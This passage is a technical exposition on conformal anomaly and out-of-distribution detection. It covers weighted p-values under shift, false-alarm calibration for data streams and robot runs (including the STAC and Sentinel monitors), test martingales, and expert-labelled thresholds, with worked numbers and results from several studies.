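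$$\frac{3 + 3 \times 3 + 1 \times 0.5}{3 + 20 \times 3 + 80 \times 0.5} = \frac{12.5}{103} = 0.121,$$

and the photograph passes. High scores are mostly a feature of night photographs, which are now common.

The proof follows the rank argument for the unweighted p-value. Suppose you know the $n+1$ inputs but not which one is new. If the new one is $x_j$, the density of the arrangement is $g(x_j)$ times the product of $f(x_i)$ over the others, which equals $w(x_j)$ times the product of $f$ over all $n+1$ inputs. This second product is the same for every $j$, so the probability that $x_j$ is the new input is $w(x_j)$ divided by the total weight of the $n+1$ inputs.

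The inputs whose p-value would be at most $\alpha$ if they were the new one have at most $\alpha$ of the total weight. This follows from the same counting argument as before, with weights in place of counts. The new input is therefore one of them with probability at most $\alpha$.

### Three conditions

First, the weights have to account for the entire change. Weights for day and night are correct only if ordinary photographs from each group still score as they did at calibration. A dirty lens breaks this condition because it changes the photographs within each group. The user also has to keep the same definition of normal, since weighting can't determine whether a new kind of vehicle belongs to the intended distribution.

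Second, the calibration distribution has to cover the ordinary inputs that arrive in deployment. If the calibration set comes from a camera that never recorded snow, there are no snow scenes to give more weight to. Hennhöfer and colleagues state this as a requirement for the weighted mode of nonconform. An input that is very rare at calibration causes a milder form of the same problem, because its own weight appears in the numerator. Even with the highest score of all, its p-value can't be lower than

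$$\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

In the camera example this is 0.005 for a day photograph and 0.029 for a night photograph, so a detector with a limit of 2% would never flag a night photograph.

Third, the ratio has to be correct. If the user uses an estimate $\hat w$ learned from separate data, the p-values are exactly valid for the distribution with density proportional to $\hat w(x) f(x)$, which may differ from the real one. By the first bound of this section, the false alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$ plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. Estimating weights when there is no shift can therefore weaken a guarantee that would have held without them.

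If only the mix of groups has shifted, and the user can identify the groups, separate thresholds for each group are safer. Their guarantees hold for any mix, so nobody has to estimate how common night photographs have become. But 20 night photographs can't support a false alarm limit below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

### Estimating the ratio when some inputs are OOD

The usual way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a 75% probability of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is 75/25, or 3. Training the classifier doesn't require labels showing which inputs are ordinary. If it is trained on whole images, it may separate the two samples almost perfectly, for instance by some trace of the camera, and the estimated weights are then either close to zero or very large.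 A simpler option is to train the classifier on the detector's score alone, since the p-value is based on comparing only scores.

But the deployment sample contains whatever arrives, including the inputs the detector is supposed to catch. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD inputs in it. The classifier then learns the ratio for the mixture of ordinary and OOD inputs. Even if it learns that ratio perfectly, the theorem now limits the share of *all* deployment inputs that the detector flags:

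$$(1-\pi) \times \text{false alarm rate} + \pi \times \text{detection power} \le \alpha.$$

The false alarm rate is therefore at most $\alpha/(1-\pi)$, which is only slightly more than $\alpha$ when OOD inputs are rare. But detection power is at most $\alpha/\pi$. With a 5% limit and 20% OOD inputs, the detector catches at most a quarter of the OOD inputs.

The detector can also miss rare OOD inputs if they resemble one another. Suppose a new kind of object makes up 2% of deployment inputs, while only one ordinary input in 10,000 looks like it, and nothing else has changed. The estimated ratio for these objects is about 200. With 1,000 calibration examples, their smallest possible p-value is about 0.17, so the detector accepts all of them. With the correct ratio of 1, the p-value could have been as low as 0.001. The classifier can't distinguish a frequent anomaly from a change in what is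 normal, because both make certain inputs more common.

Users can reduce this risk by estimating weights from quantities only weakly related to whether an input is OOD, such as the time of day or the camera used. They then rely more on the first condition, that scores haven't changed for a given time and camera. They can also have a person remove the OOD inputs from the deployment sample before estimating the weights, or they can cap the largest weights. Capping limits the loss of power but makes the estimated ratio less accurate.

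### What weighting costs and repairs

Hennhöfer and colleagues tested weighting under a shift they constructed. They used an isolation forest on the Shuttle data and selected records by their position along the direction in which ordinary records vary most, so that deployment records differed from calibration records. They compared equal weights, weights estimated by logistic regression, and "oracle" weights from the true density ratio. They report that weighting restored control of the false discovery rate on average, at a nominal level of 10%.

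This test is favourable because selecting records from one archive guarantees that the calibration data cover the deployment data, and because logistic regression can easily learn a shift along a single direction. The test also measures the false discovery rate, not the false alarm rate.

The cost is clearest when calibration data are scarce. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, measure it by the effective sample size,

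$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative. The 100 photographs in the camera example are worth 50. As the weights concentrate on fewer examples, p-values become coarser, and the smallest possible one may be too large for the detector to flag anything.

Randomization removes this floor, as it does for unweighted p-values, but it adds noise in proportion to the new input's weight. A night photograph that scores above all 100 calibration photographs gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.029. With a 1% limit, the detector flags it about one time in three, no matter how far above them it scores. Hennhöfer and Preisach propose a weighted version of the smooth curve that nonconform offers. This version has no floor and adds no noise, but it is valid only in the limit of large samples.

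They compared these options on nine tabular data sets, each split at random 20 times, with about 5% anomalies in the test sets and a nominal false discovery rate of 10%. They estimated the weights with a random forest. The pattern appears in six of the data sets.

| Data set | Calibration examples | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted, randomized | Weighted, smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 41.7% |
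| WDBC | 178 | 28.0% | 0% | 9.0% | 35.0% |
| Cardio | 827 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| Musk | 1,482 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Satellite | 2,199 | 25.9% | 24.9% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| Mammography | 5,461 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 7.7% |

*Average share of anomalies detected.*

The largest loss is on WDBC, where the calibration set was already barely large enough to allow detections. With 178 calibration examples and 92 test records, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has to flag at least six records or none, and each test set contained only about five anomalies. A slight increase in the smallest p-value was enough to stop all detections.

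Because the splits were random, the ordinary records had not shifted and the correct weights were all equal. The experiment therefore measures the loss from unnecessary weighting and can't show whether weighting corrects for a shift. The anomalies in the test sets probably added to the loss, because a classifier would use them to tell the test sets from the calibration data. The selection procedure probably did too. The weighted methods used a different one, by Jin and Candès, because weighted p-values can lack the kind of positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires.

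The smooth curve detected the most anomalies on every data set in the table except Musk, where all the methods found every anomaly. Its average false discovery rate was at most 11.2% on any of the nine data sets, and with 20 splits the excess over 10% could be due to chance. These results are encouraging for a method without a finite-sample guarantee, but they come from data with no shift.

### Checking p-values of inputs known to be normal

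Under exchangeability, the p-values of ordinary inputs are uniform, apart from rounding and ties, so about 5% should be at or below 0.05 and 10% at or below 0.1. A user with deployment inputs known to be ordinary can check this by computing their p-values. If too many are small, the detector raises more false alarms than it should.

Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, applied this check to simulated proton collisions. A new particle would appear as an excess of unusual collisions around one mass, so physicists examine a window of masses and use the collisions on either side, the sidebands, as examples of ordinary ones. Here the ordinary collisions inside the window correspond to ordinary deployment inputs. The score came from a classifier trained to tell collisions in the window from those in the sidebands.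 The classifier didn't use the mass, but other features of a collision vary with its mass, so ordinary collisions scored slightly higher inside the window (0.292 on average) than in the sidebands (0.283).

That small difference was enough to push the false alarm rate above the nominal 5%. The simulation records which collisions are background, so false alarms can be counted directly. The detector flagged 8.7% of the background collisions in the window, with a standard error of about 0.2 points. By the bounds above, the score distributions must differ by at least about 3.7% in total variation, and the density ratio must exceed about 1.7 somewhere.

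| Calibration | Share of background flagged at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| Sidebands, unweighted | 8.7% |
| Sidebands, weighted | 5.0% |
| Other background collisions from the window | 4.5% |

The unweighted rate stayed near 8.7% whether Araz and Spannowsky calibrated on 100 sideband collisions or 380,000. Weighting brought it back to 5%. A classifier estimated the ratio used for weighting from the scores of all collisions in the window, without knowing which were background.

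The excess matters even more when someone counts flags. Of about 62,000 collisions in the window, only 377 contained the simulated new particle. The unweighted detector's flags exceeded the expected 5% by about 46 standard deviations, which would look like an overwhelming discovery. The weighted detector flagged 3,116 collisions, compared with a corrected expectation of 3,103.

Weighting also made the new particle harder to detect. When Araz and Spannowsky set the share of real signal in the window to 1%, the median p-value of a signal collision rose from 0.049 to 0.087. Most of this rise corrects an error, although they describe it as a trade-off for validity. An unweighted p-value of 0.05 corresponded to a false alarm rate of 8.7%, so the old median of 0.049 was too low by a factor of about 1.7. With 5% signal, the weighted median rose further, to 0.105. This additional rise is probably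 a real loss of sensitivity, because the classifier had learned part of the signal as background.

False alarms did not increase when the signal contaminated the weights. Araz and Spannowsky raised the share of signal in the window to 20%, and the weighted false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. The signal had high scores, so it increased the weights of high-scoring calibration examples, which made inputs with similar scores look more ordinary. OOD inputs with low scores could instead raise the false alarm rate, but by no more than a factor of $1/(1-\pi)$ if the classifier learns the mixture correctly.

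Outside a simulation, someone has to establish which deployment inputs are ordinary, and the check needs a fair number of them. With $m$ such inputs and $n$ calibration examples, the standard error of the measured rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(\frac1m + \frac1n\right)}.$$

For $\alpha = 5\%$ and 1,000 calibration examples, the standard deviation of the measured false alarm rate is 2.3 percentage points with 100 verified inputs and 1.2 points with 500. A true rate of 8.7% would usually stand out with 500 inputs but could easily pass as chance with 100. Neither sample is much use for checking a limit of 0.1%, because 500 ordinary inputs should produce only 0.5 false alarms on average.

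Errors in different groups can also cancel out, making the overall result look good. In an artificial example by Araz and Spannowsky with six groups, the pooled p-values looked uniform, but the group averages ranged from 0.66 in the first group to 0.33 in the last, when each should have been 0.5. Ordinary inputs from the last group would raise too many alarms, and those from the first too few.

The verified inputs should be a random sample of the ordinary ones. Reviewing only flagged inputs still gives a lower bound on the false alarm rate. Suppose a detector with a 5% limit on false alarms flags 870 of 10,000 inputs, and reviewers find that 850 of those were ordinary. At most 10,000 inputs were ordinary, so the detector flagged at least 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Without review, the 870 flags could be due to a shift in the ordinary inputs, a large number of OOD inputs, or both.

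Verified inputs can also replace the old calibration set. Ninety-nine are enough to limit the marginal false-alarm rate to 1% without estimating a density ratio, provided that later ordinary inputs are exchangeable with them. Weighting is more useful when a user has thousands of unlabelled inputs from deployment but can't get 99 of them checked, though the user then has no direct way to test whether the weights worked.

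## Data streams, robots and systems in use

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per frame, the detector raises 108 false alarms an hour on average. Keeping the average to at most one false alarm in an eight-hour day would require a rate of about one in 864,000 frames. A conformal detector needs at least 863,999 calibration examples to flag anything at that level.

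How often alarms interrupt the operator depends on how the flagged frames are spread over time, as well as on the per-frame rate. If the 108 frames flagged in an hour are evenly spaced, the operator gets an alarm every 33 seconds. If they are consecutive, the operator gets one alarm that hour, lasting 3.6 seconds.

The chance of an alarm during a task is just as uncertain. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps to finish a job and each step has a 1% false alarm rate. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

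$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If the same 1% of runs cause alarms at every step, the chance of at least one alarm in a run is 1%. If every run causes an alarm at exactly one step, that chance is 100%. All three cases satisfy the same per-step guarantee.

An operator could react only when three frames in a row are flagged. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame and occurred at a rate of 0.1%, three in a row would happen about once a year in continuous use. But an odd reflection that scores high in one frame will probably score high in the next few, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

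### Ten thousand frames from ten drives

Dependence also reduces the value of the calibration data. If a calibration set contains $N$ frames, with $m$ from each recording, the share of them above a given threshold is about as precise as one from

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two frames of the same recording in whether they exceed the threshold. With 1,000 frames from each of ten drives and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 frames are worth about 99. Even a million frames from each drive would be worth only about 100.

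A random split of the frames hides this problem because it puts neighbouring frames from the same drive into both the calibration set and the test set. The measured false alarm rate then comes out close to the target, but it applies only to further frames from the same ten drives. To estimate the rate on a new drive, the user has to keep whole drives out of the calibration set and test on those.

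### One score for each run

Both problems have the same remedy when the work comes in separate runs, such as trips, robot tasks or conversations with a chatbot. The user treats a whole run as one example:

1. Collect $M$ ordinary runs and record the largest score in each.
2. Sort these $M$ maxima and take the $k$-th highest as the threshold, where $k$ is $\alpha(M+1)$ rounded down.
3. In use, raise an alarm as soon as any score in the run exceeds the threshold.

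A run causes an alarm exactly when its largest score exceeds the threshold. The rank argument for single inputs therefore applies to runs, and the probability that an ordinary run causes any false alarm is at most $\alpha$. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, but the runs must be exchangeable.

The threshold is much higher than one set on individual steps. With 99 runs of 100 steps and a 1% limit per run, it is the highest of all 9,900 step scores. If the steps were independent, the false alarm rate would be about 0.01% per step. The sample sizes from the earlier sections are now numbers of runs, so a 5% limit requires at least 19 ordinary runs to hold on average over calibration sets, or 59 to hold with 95% confidence.

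Exchangeability also requires run lengths to follow the same distribution in calibration and in use. A longer run has more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold calibrated on 20-second tasks gives no guarantee for a robot that works for an hour without a break.

### STAC, a monitor for robot policies

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, applied whole-run calibration to robots that learn from demonstrations. A robot's policy is the network that turns its observations into movements. The policies in these experiments plan 16 actions at a time, carry out the first four or eight, and then plan again, so successive plans overlap for several future actions.

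The detector, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), measures how much the plan changes in this overlap. There may be several good ways to do a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, so two single plans can differ even when nothing is wrong. STAC instead draws a batch of 32 or 256 plans at each planning step and computes a statistical distance between the old batch and the new one. If $D_i$ is the distance at the $i$-th comparison, the score after $j$ comparisons is

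$$\eta_j = D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_j.$$

Because the distances are not negative, the score never falls, so its final value in a run is also its largest. Laxhammar and Falkman used the same technique for ships. Some of the distances Agia tried are sampling estimates of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be slightly negative. With those, it would be safer to record the score's largest value than its last.

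The threshold is the 95th percentile of the final scores of successful runs. If a new successful run is drawn independently from the same source as the calibration runs, the theorem guarantees at most a 5% chance that it ever causes an alarm.

Each simulated task had 50 calibration runs, and the physical robot task had ten. Ten runs are too few to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Even with the highest of the ten scores as the threshold, the rate averages 1/11, or 9.1%, and it exceeds 26% for about one calibration set in twenty. Fifty runs are enough to keep the average rate below 5%, but not to ensure with 95% confidence that a particular calibration set stays within that limit.

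In one simulated task, two robot arms fold the three lids of a box. When Agia tested the policy on boxes with sizes and proportions outside the range of the demonstrations, its success rate fell from 91% to 41%. In the table, a false alarm is an alarm at any time during a successful run.

| Detector | False alarms, familiar boxes | False alarms, changed boxes | Failures detected, changed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
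| STAC, maximum mean discrepancy | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| STAC, reverse Kullback–Leibler | 5% | 3% | 93% |
| STAC, forward Kullback–Leibler | 10% | 15% | 99% |
| Variance of the planned actions | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Distance in the policy's own features | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance in CLIP features | 5% | 100% | 100% |

*Averages over three repetitions. The first three rows differ in the distance between batches of plans.*

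The last two detectors measure how unfamiliar the scene looks, and they flagged every successful run with a changed box. Whether those alarms were false depends on the definition of normal, as with the blurred dog. They were all false for a user who wants the robot stopped only when it is about to fail.

STAC's low false-alarm rates on changed boxes are an experimental result that the theorem doesn't cover. They make sense if the policy plans steadily whenever it can handle the new box, but another kind of change could make successful runs less steady. A slow run could also cause a false alarm, because STAC adds up more distances before the run succeeds.

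STAC also misses many failures in which the robot steadily does the wrong thing, and detected only 44% of them in tests designed around such failures. Agia therefore combined it with GPT-4o or a similar model, which checks video of the run to assess whether the robot is making progress. The combined system, called Sentinel, detected 93% of these failures, but the false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points.

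The video judge has no calibrated threshold, so STAC's guarantee doesn't extend to the combination. On the box task, Sentinel raised false alarms in 14% of successful runs with familiar boxes and 10% with changed ones. When GPT-4o was the judge and received only the latest image instead of a video, it reported a failure in every successful run.

The physical robot had to push a chair under a table. In ten successful and ten failed runs, STAC detected eight failures and Sentinel detected all ten, each with one false alarm. One false alarm in ten successful runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so this test shows that the method can work on a real machine but gives only a very imprecise estimate of its false alarm rate.

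### Streams without an end

Surveillance cameras and servers run with no set end. One way to limit false alarms over such a stream is to make the threshold stricter with every input, for example by flagging the $t$-th input only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/(t(t+1))$. These thresholds add up to $\alpha$ over an infinite stream, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. But for $\alpha = 1\%$, the threshold at the thousandth input is about one in 100 million, and reaching a p-value that small requires about 100 million calibration examples.

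Test martingales combine evidence from many inputs instead. They work like betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each new p-value $p_t$, which multiplies the money by a factor $f(p_t)$. The bet is fair if the factor averages one when the p-value is uniform. One such bet is

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by five, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it.

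If nothing has changed, the money $M_t$ stays at one on average whatever happened before, and such a process is called a martingale. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, then states that

$$\Pr\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the bettor starts with one unit and stops on reaching $1/\alpha$. In a fair game the bettor can't end up with more than one unit on average, so the probability of stopping times $1/\alpha$ is at most one. A detector that raises an alarm when the bettor's money reaches 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

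The bets are fair only if each p-value is uniformly distributed whatever the earlier ones were. This holds if the stream is exchangeable and the detector compares each new input with all the earlier ones, breaking ties at random. It doesn't hold for p-values from one fixed calibration set, because they are all affected by how that set happens to differ from the distribution it was drawn from. A bettor who learned those differences could win even if the distribution of inputs never changed.

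The null hypothesis has also changed to exchangeability of the whole stream, so an alarm is evidence against that but doesn't identify the responsible input. With 999 earlier inputs, even the most unusual new one typically has a p-value no lower than about 0.001, which multiplies the money by about 16. A single strange picture is therefore not enough to reach an alarm threshold of 100.

The detector also reacts slowly after a long quiet period, because the bettor usually loses money on ordinary inputs. After 100 ordinary inputs, the bettor typically has less than a millionth of a unit left. Starting from a typical amount at that point, the bettor needs about fifteen p-values of 0.01 in a row to reach 100 units, compared with three at the start.

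A faster version adds a new bettor with one unit of money before every input and raises an alarm when the bettors' combined money reaches 10,000. Six p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough to trigger it. If nothing changes, the alarm comes after at least 10,000 inputs on average. This guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually come, and the limit applies only to the average wait.

None of this makes video frames exchangeable. When a car drives into a tunnel, many consecutive frames may look unusual compared with the earlier ones, so the bettor wins quickly and the detector raises an alarm. The alarm is correct because the frames are not exchangeable, but the driver would consider it false. Betting on one summary score per trip avoids this if the trips are exchangeable, but the detector can then detect a change only after several trips.

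### Sensors whose normal behaviour drifts

Industrial signals often drift or follow daily cycles, so a detector that treats every departure from exchangeability as a fault would be of little use. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) lets the comparison set change along with the signal. The method forecasts the signal with a time-series foundation model, a large network that is trained on many kinds of signal and can forecast a new one without further training. Each reading's score is the absolute error of its forecast.

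The method, called $W_1$-ACAS, computes a weighted p-value for each score against past scores. After every ten readings, it adjusts the weights so that the recent p-values look more uniform. The quantity it tries to reduce is

$$\int_0^1 \big|\Pr(p \le \alpha) - \alpha\big|\, d\alpha,$$

which is the gap between the actual and the nominal alarm rate, averaged over all possible levels. If recent p-values have been too small, the update gives more weight to large past errors and later p-values rise. The weights always add up to at least 99, so the smallest possible p-value is never above 1%.

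The guarantee claimed for $W_1$-ACAS is the weighted bound by Barber and colleagues. This bound depends on total variation distances that are unknown for a real signal, so it gives users no number to rely on. It also requires fixed weights, but $W_1$-ACAS learns its weights from the signal. Extending the theorem to learned weights needs a separate argument, though Martinez Gil and colleagues present their bound as a direct application of it.

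Combining forecasts also weakens the method's guarantee. The method forecasts each reading from one to 15 steps ahead, computes a p-value for each forecast and takes the median. The median of valid p-values may not be a valid p-value. If all 15 are valid at level $\alpha$, on average at most $15\alpha$ of them are at or below $\alpha$. The median is at or below $\alpha$ only when at least eight of them are, so its false alarm rate can be as high as $15\alpha/8$, or 9.4% when $\alpha$ is 5%. When the 15 forecasts tend to err together, the actual rate should be closer to 5%.

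Martinez Gil and colleagues tested the method on seven public collections of signals with labelled anomalies, using three forecasting models. They compared it with ordinary conformal p-values from the anomaly-free first part of each signal.

| Forecasting model | False alarm rate, fixed calibration | False alarm rate, adaptive | Gap from nominal, fixed | Gap from nominal, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
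| Chronos | 11.1% | 7.7% | 3.8 points | 2.5 points |
| TTM | 12.0% | 8.2% | 4.4 points | 2.9 points |
| TiRex | 10.7% | 8.4% | 3.8 points | 2.5 points |

*Means over the seven collections. The gap is the absolute difference between the measured rate and the threshold.*

For every signal, the evaluation used the anomaly labels to find the threshold with the best detection score, then recorded the false alarm rate at that threshold. The rates in the table are therefore not what a user would get after asking for 5%, and a user without labels couldn't choose the threshold this way. The gaps are more informative because they compare each rate with its own nominal level, but they don't show whether the rate was too high or too low.

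A small gap between the nominal and actual false alarm rates does not mean a detector is useful. On the Yahoo collection with Chronos, the average gap was only 0.7 points, but the false alarm rate averaged 7.4% with a standard deviation of 25 points between signals. This would happen if the best threshold for a few signals was close to 1. A detector with that threshold would be useless because it flags nearly everything, but its gap would be small because its nominal rate is also close to 100%.

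Adaptation helped most on MSL, a collection of spacecraft telemetry. With Chronos, the adaptive method reduced the false alarm rate from 31.0% under fixed calibration to 3.3%, and the gap from 15.9 to 2.2 points. On NAB, another collection, the two methods had almost the same false alarm rates. Simulated signals allowed a more direct test because the correct p-values were known. When the signal's average drifted or jumped every 500 steps, the adaptive p-values stayed closer to the correct distribution than those from a fixed set or from the latest 2,000 readings.

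The method can't distinguish a new normal state from a lasting fault. Martinez Gil and colleagues observe that it flags the start of an anomalous stretch and then quickly adapts to it, and they consider the smaller number of alarms an advantage. This is an advantage if an engineer acts on the first alarm, but if nobody does, the method may soon stop flagging a failing pump.

### Labels from experts during use

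The scheme by Vishwakarma and colleagues, described in the first section, bounds the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal, which is the opposite error from the one a conformal detector bounds. In the experiments, the expert labelled every flagged input and a random 20% of the accepted ones, so each OOD input found in that sample counted as five.

The system recalculates its estimate after every input. An ordinary confidence limit is guaranteed only for one time chosen in advance, so over thousands of updates it would probably fail at least once. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use a time-uniform confidence sequence, which has a stated probability of holding at all times simultaneously. Like Ville's inequality, it comes from martingale theory.

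The system, which sends everything to the expert at first, can begin to accept inputs only when the margin of error is no larger than the limit on misses. With $N$ known OOD inputs, $L$ candidate thresholds and a failure probability of $\delta$, this margin is

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{3}{N}\left[2\log\log\frac{3N}{2} + \log\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}.$$

For a 5% limit, $\delta = 0.2$ and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the wait is about 16,600 OOD inputs. In their experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues used the same formula with smaller constants, which they tuned by simulating coin tosses. The smaller constants make the wait much shorter, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

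| Share of OOD inputs | Inputs before the system accepts any | OOD inputs among them | Ordinary inputs sent to the expert | Inputs until misses are within one point of the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 13,813 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 6,701 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 3,194 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 1,416 | 40,240 |

*Averages over ten simulations with the tuned constants. The third and fourth columns follow from the first two.*

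In every case, the false alarm rate is 100% until about 354 OOD inputs have arrived, so the wait is longest where these inputs are rare.

The false alarm rate doesn't fall to zero afterwards either. In these simulations, where low scores indicate OOD inputs, ordinary scores averaged 5.5 and OOD scores averaged −6, both with a standard deviation of 4. The best threshold that misses only 5% of OOD inputs still flags 10.9% of ordinary ones. In another simulation, the average OOD score rose to −5 halfway through. After that change, the best threshold flags 16.4% of ordinary inputs, although the ordinary inputs haven't changed.

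At the old threshold, the system would miss about 8% of the new OOD inputs, and it keeps exceeding the 5% limit until it has collected enough evidence of the change. Using only the most recent OOD inputs lets it adapt faster but widens the margin of error, which causes more false alarms. A more cautious version restarts when it detects a change. It then sends every input to the expert again, so it immediately stops missing OOD inputs.

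Changes in ordinary inputs have the opposite effect. A dirty lens doesn't affect the limit on misses if the scores of OOD inputs stay the same. But it may push the scores of many ordinary pictures over the threshold, and the system won't adjust the threshold to reduce these false alarms because it controls only the miss rate.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses the expert's labels to improve the score. Whenever the expert has found enough new OOD inputs, the system trains a new scoring function to separate them from ordinary examples. A better score can lower the false alarm rate at the same limit on misses. The system adopts the new function only if it accepts more ordinary examples than the old one by a margin that allows for chance.

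The guarantee again requires that the OOD distribution stays the same. It also requires separate data for training and for setting the threshold, because a function trained on certain OOD inputs usually detects those better than new ones. The proof therefore covers a variant that estimates the misses only from inputs that arrived after the latest training, and doesn't use a new function until it has enough of these inputs. Yamada and colleagues call this variant "calibration-safe". The basic algorithm uses old OOD inputs for both purposes, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

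Neither version checks the false alarm rate on the ordinary inputs that arrive in use. Both use a fixed collection from before deployment to estimate the share of ordinary inputs they accept. If ordinary inputs later change, this estimate stays the same while the expert's workload grows.

### Counting false alarms in service

The experts' labels would be enough to measure the actual rate. If the expert finds $F$ ordinary inputs among the flagged ones and $A$ among a random fraction $q$ of the accepted ones, then

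$$\text{false alarm rate} \approx \frac{F}{F + A/q}.$$

Suppose the expert finds 900 ordinary scans among the flagged ones and 1,700 in a fifth of the accepted ones. This suggests that about 8,500 of the accepted scans are ordinary. The false alarm rate is then about 900/(900 + 8,500), or 9.6%.

Service logs may divide false alarms by total alerts or by days instead of by the number of ordinary inputs. For example, a hospital might scan 9,900 ordinary patients and 100 others in a 30-day month, using a detector that flags 297 of the ordinary patients and 80 of the others. The false alarm rate is 3%, but the log might record that 79% of alerts were false, or that there were about ten false alerts a day. A reader can't calculate the rate from either figure without also knowing the number of ordinary scans.

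A record also has to state how someone determined that an input was ordinary. An expert's review, a successful outcome and the absence of complaints are different standards. With robots, an alarm can prevent anyone from observing the outcome. Sentinel stops the robot when it raises a warning, so nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded. To measure its false alarms in service, the operator would have to let a random sample of flagged runs continue. That is reasonable when a robot is moving a chair, but not when it is driving a car.

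Low false-alarm rates take a long time to confirm, even with good labels. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of ordinary runs cause a false alarm, an operator needs 299 independent runs without one. For a system that works around the clock, confirming a rate of at most one false alarm a week with the same confidence takes about three weeks without a false alarm. This assumes that alarms occur independently and conditions stay the same, so a test in summer doesn't confirm the rate for winter.
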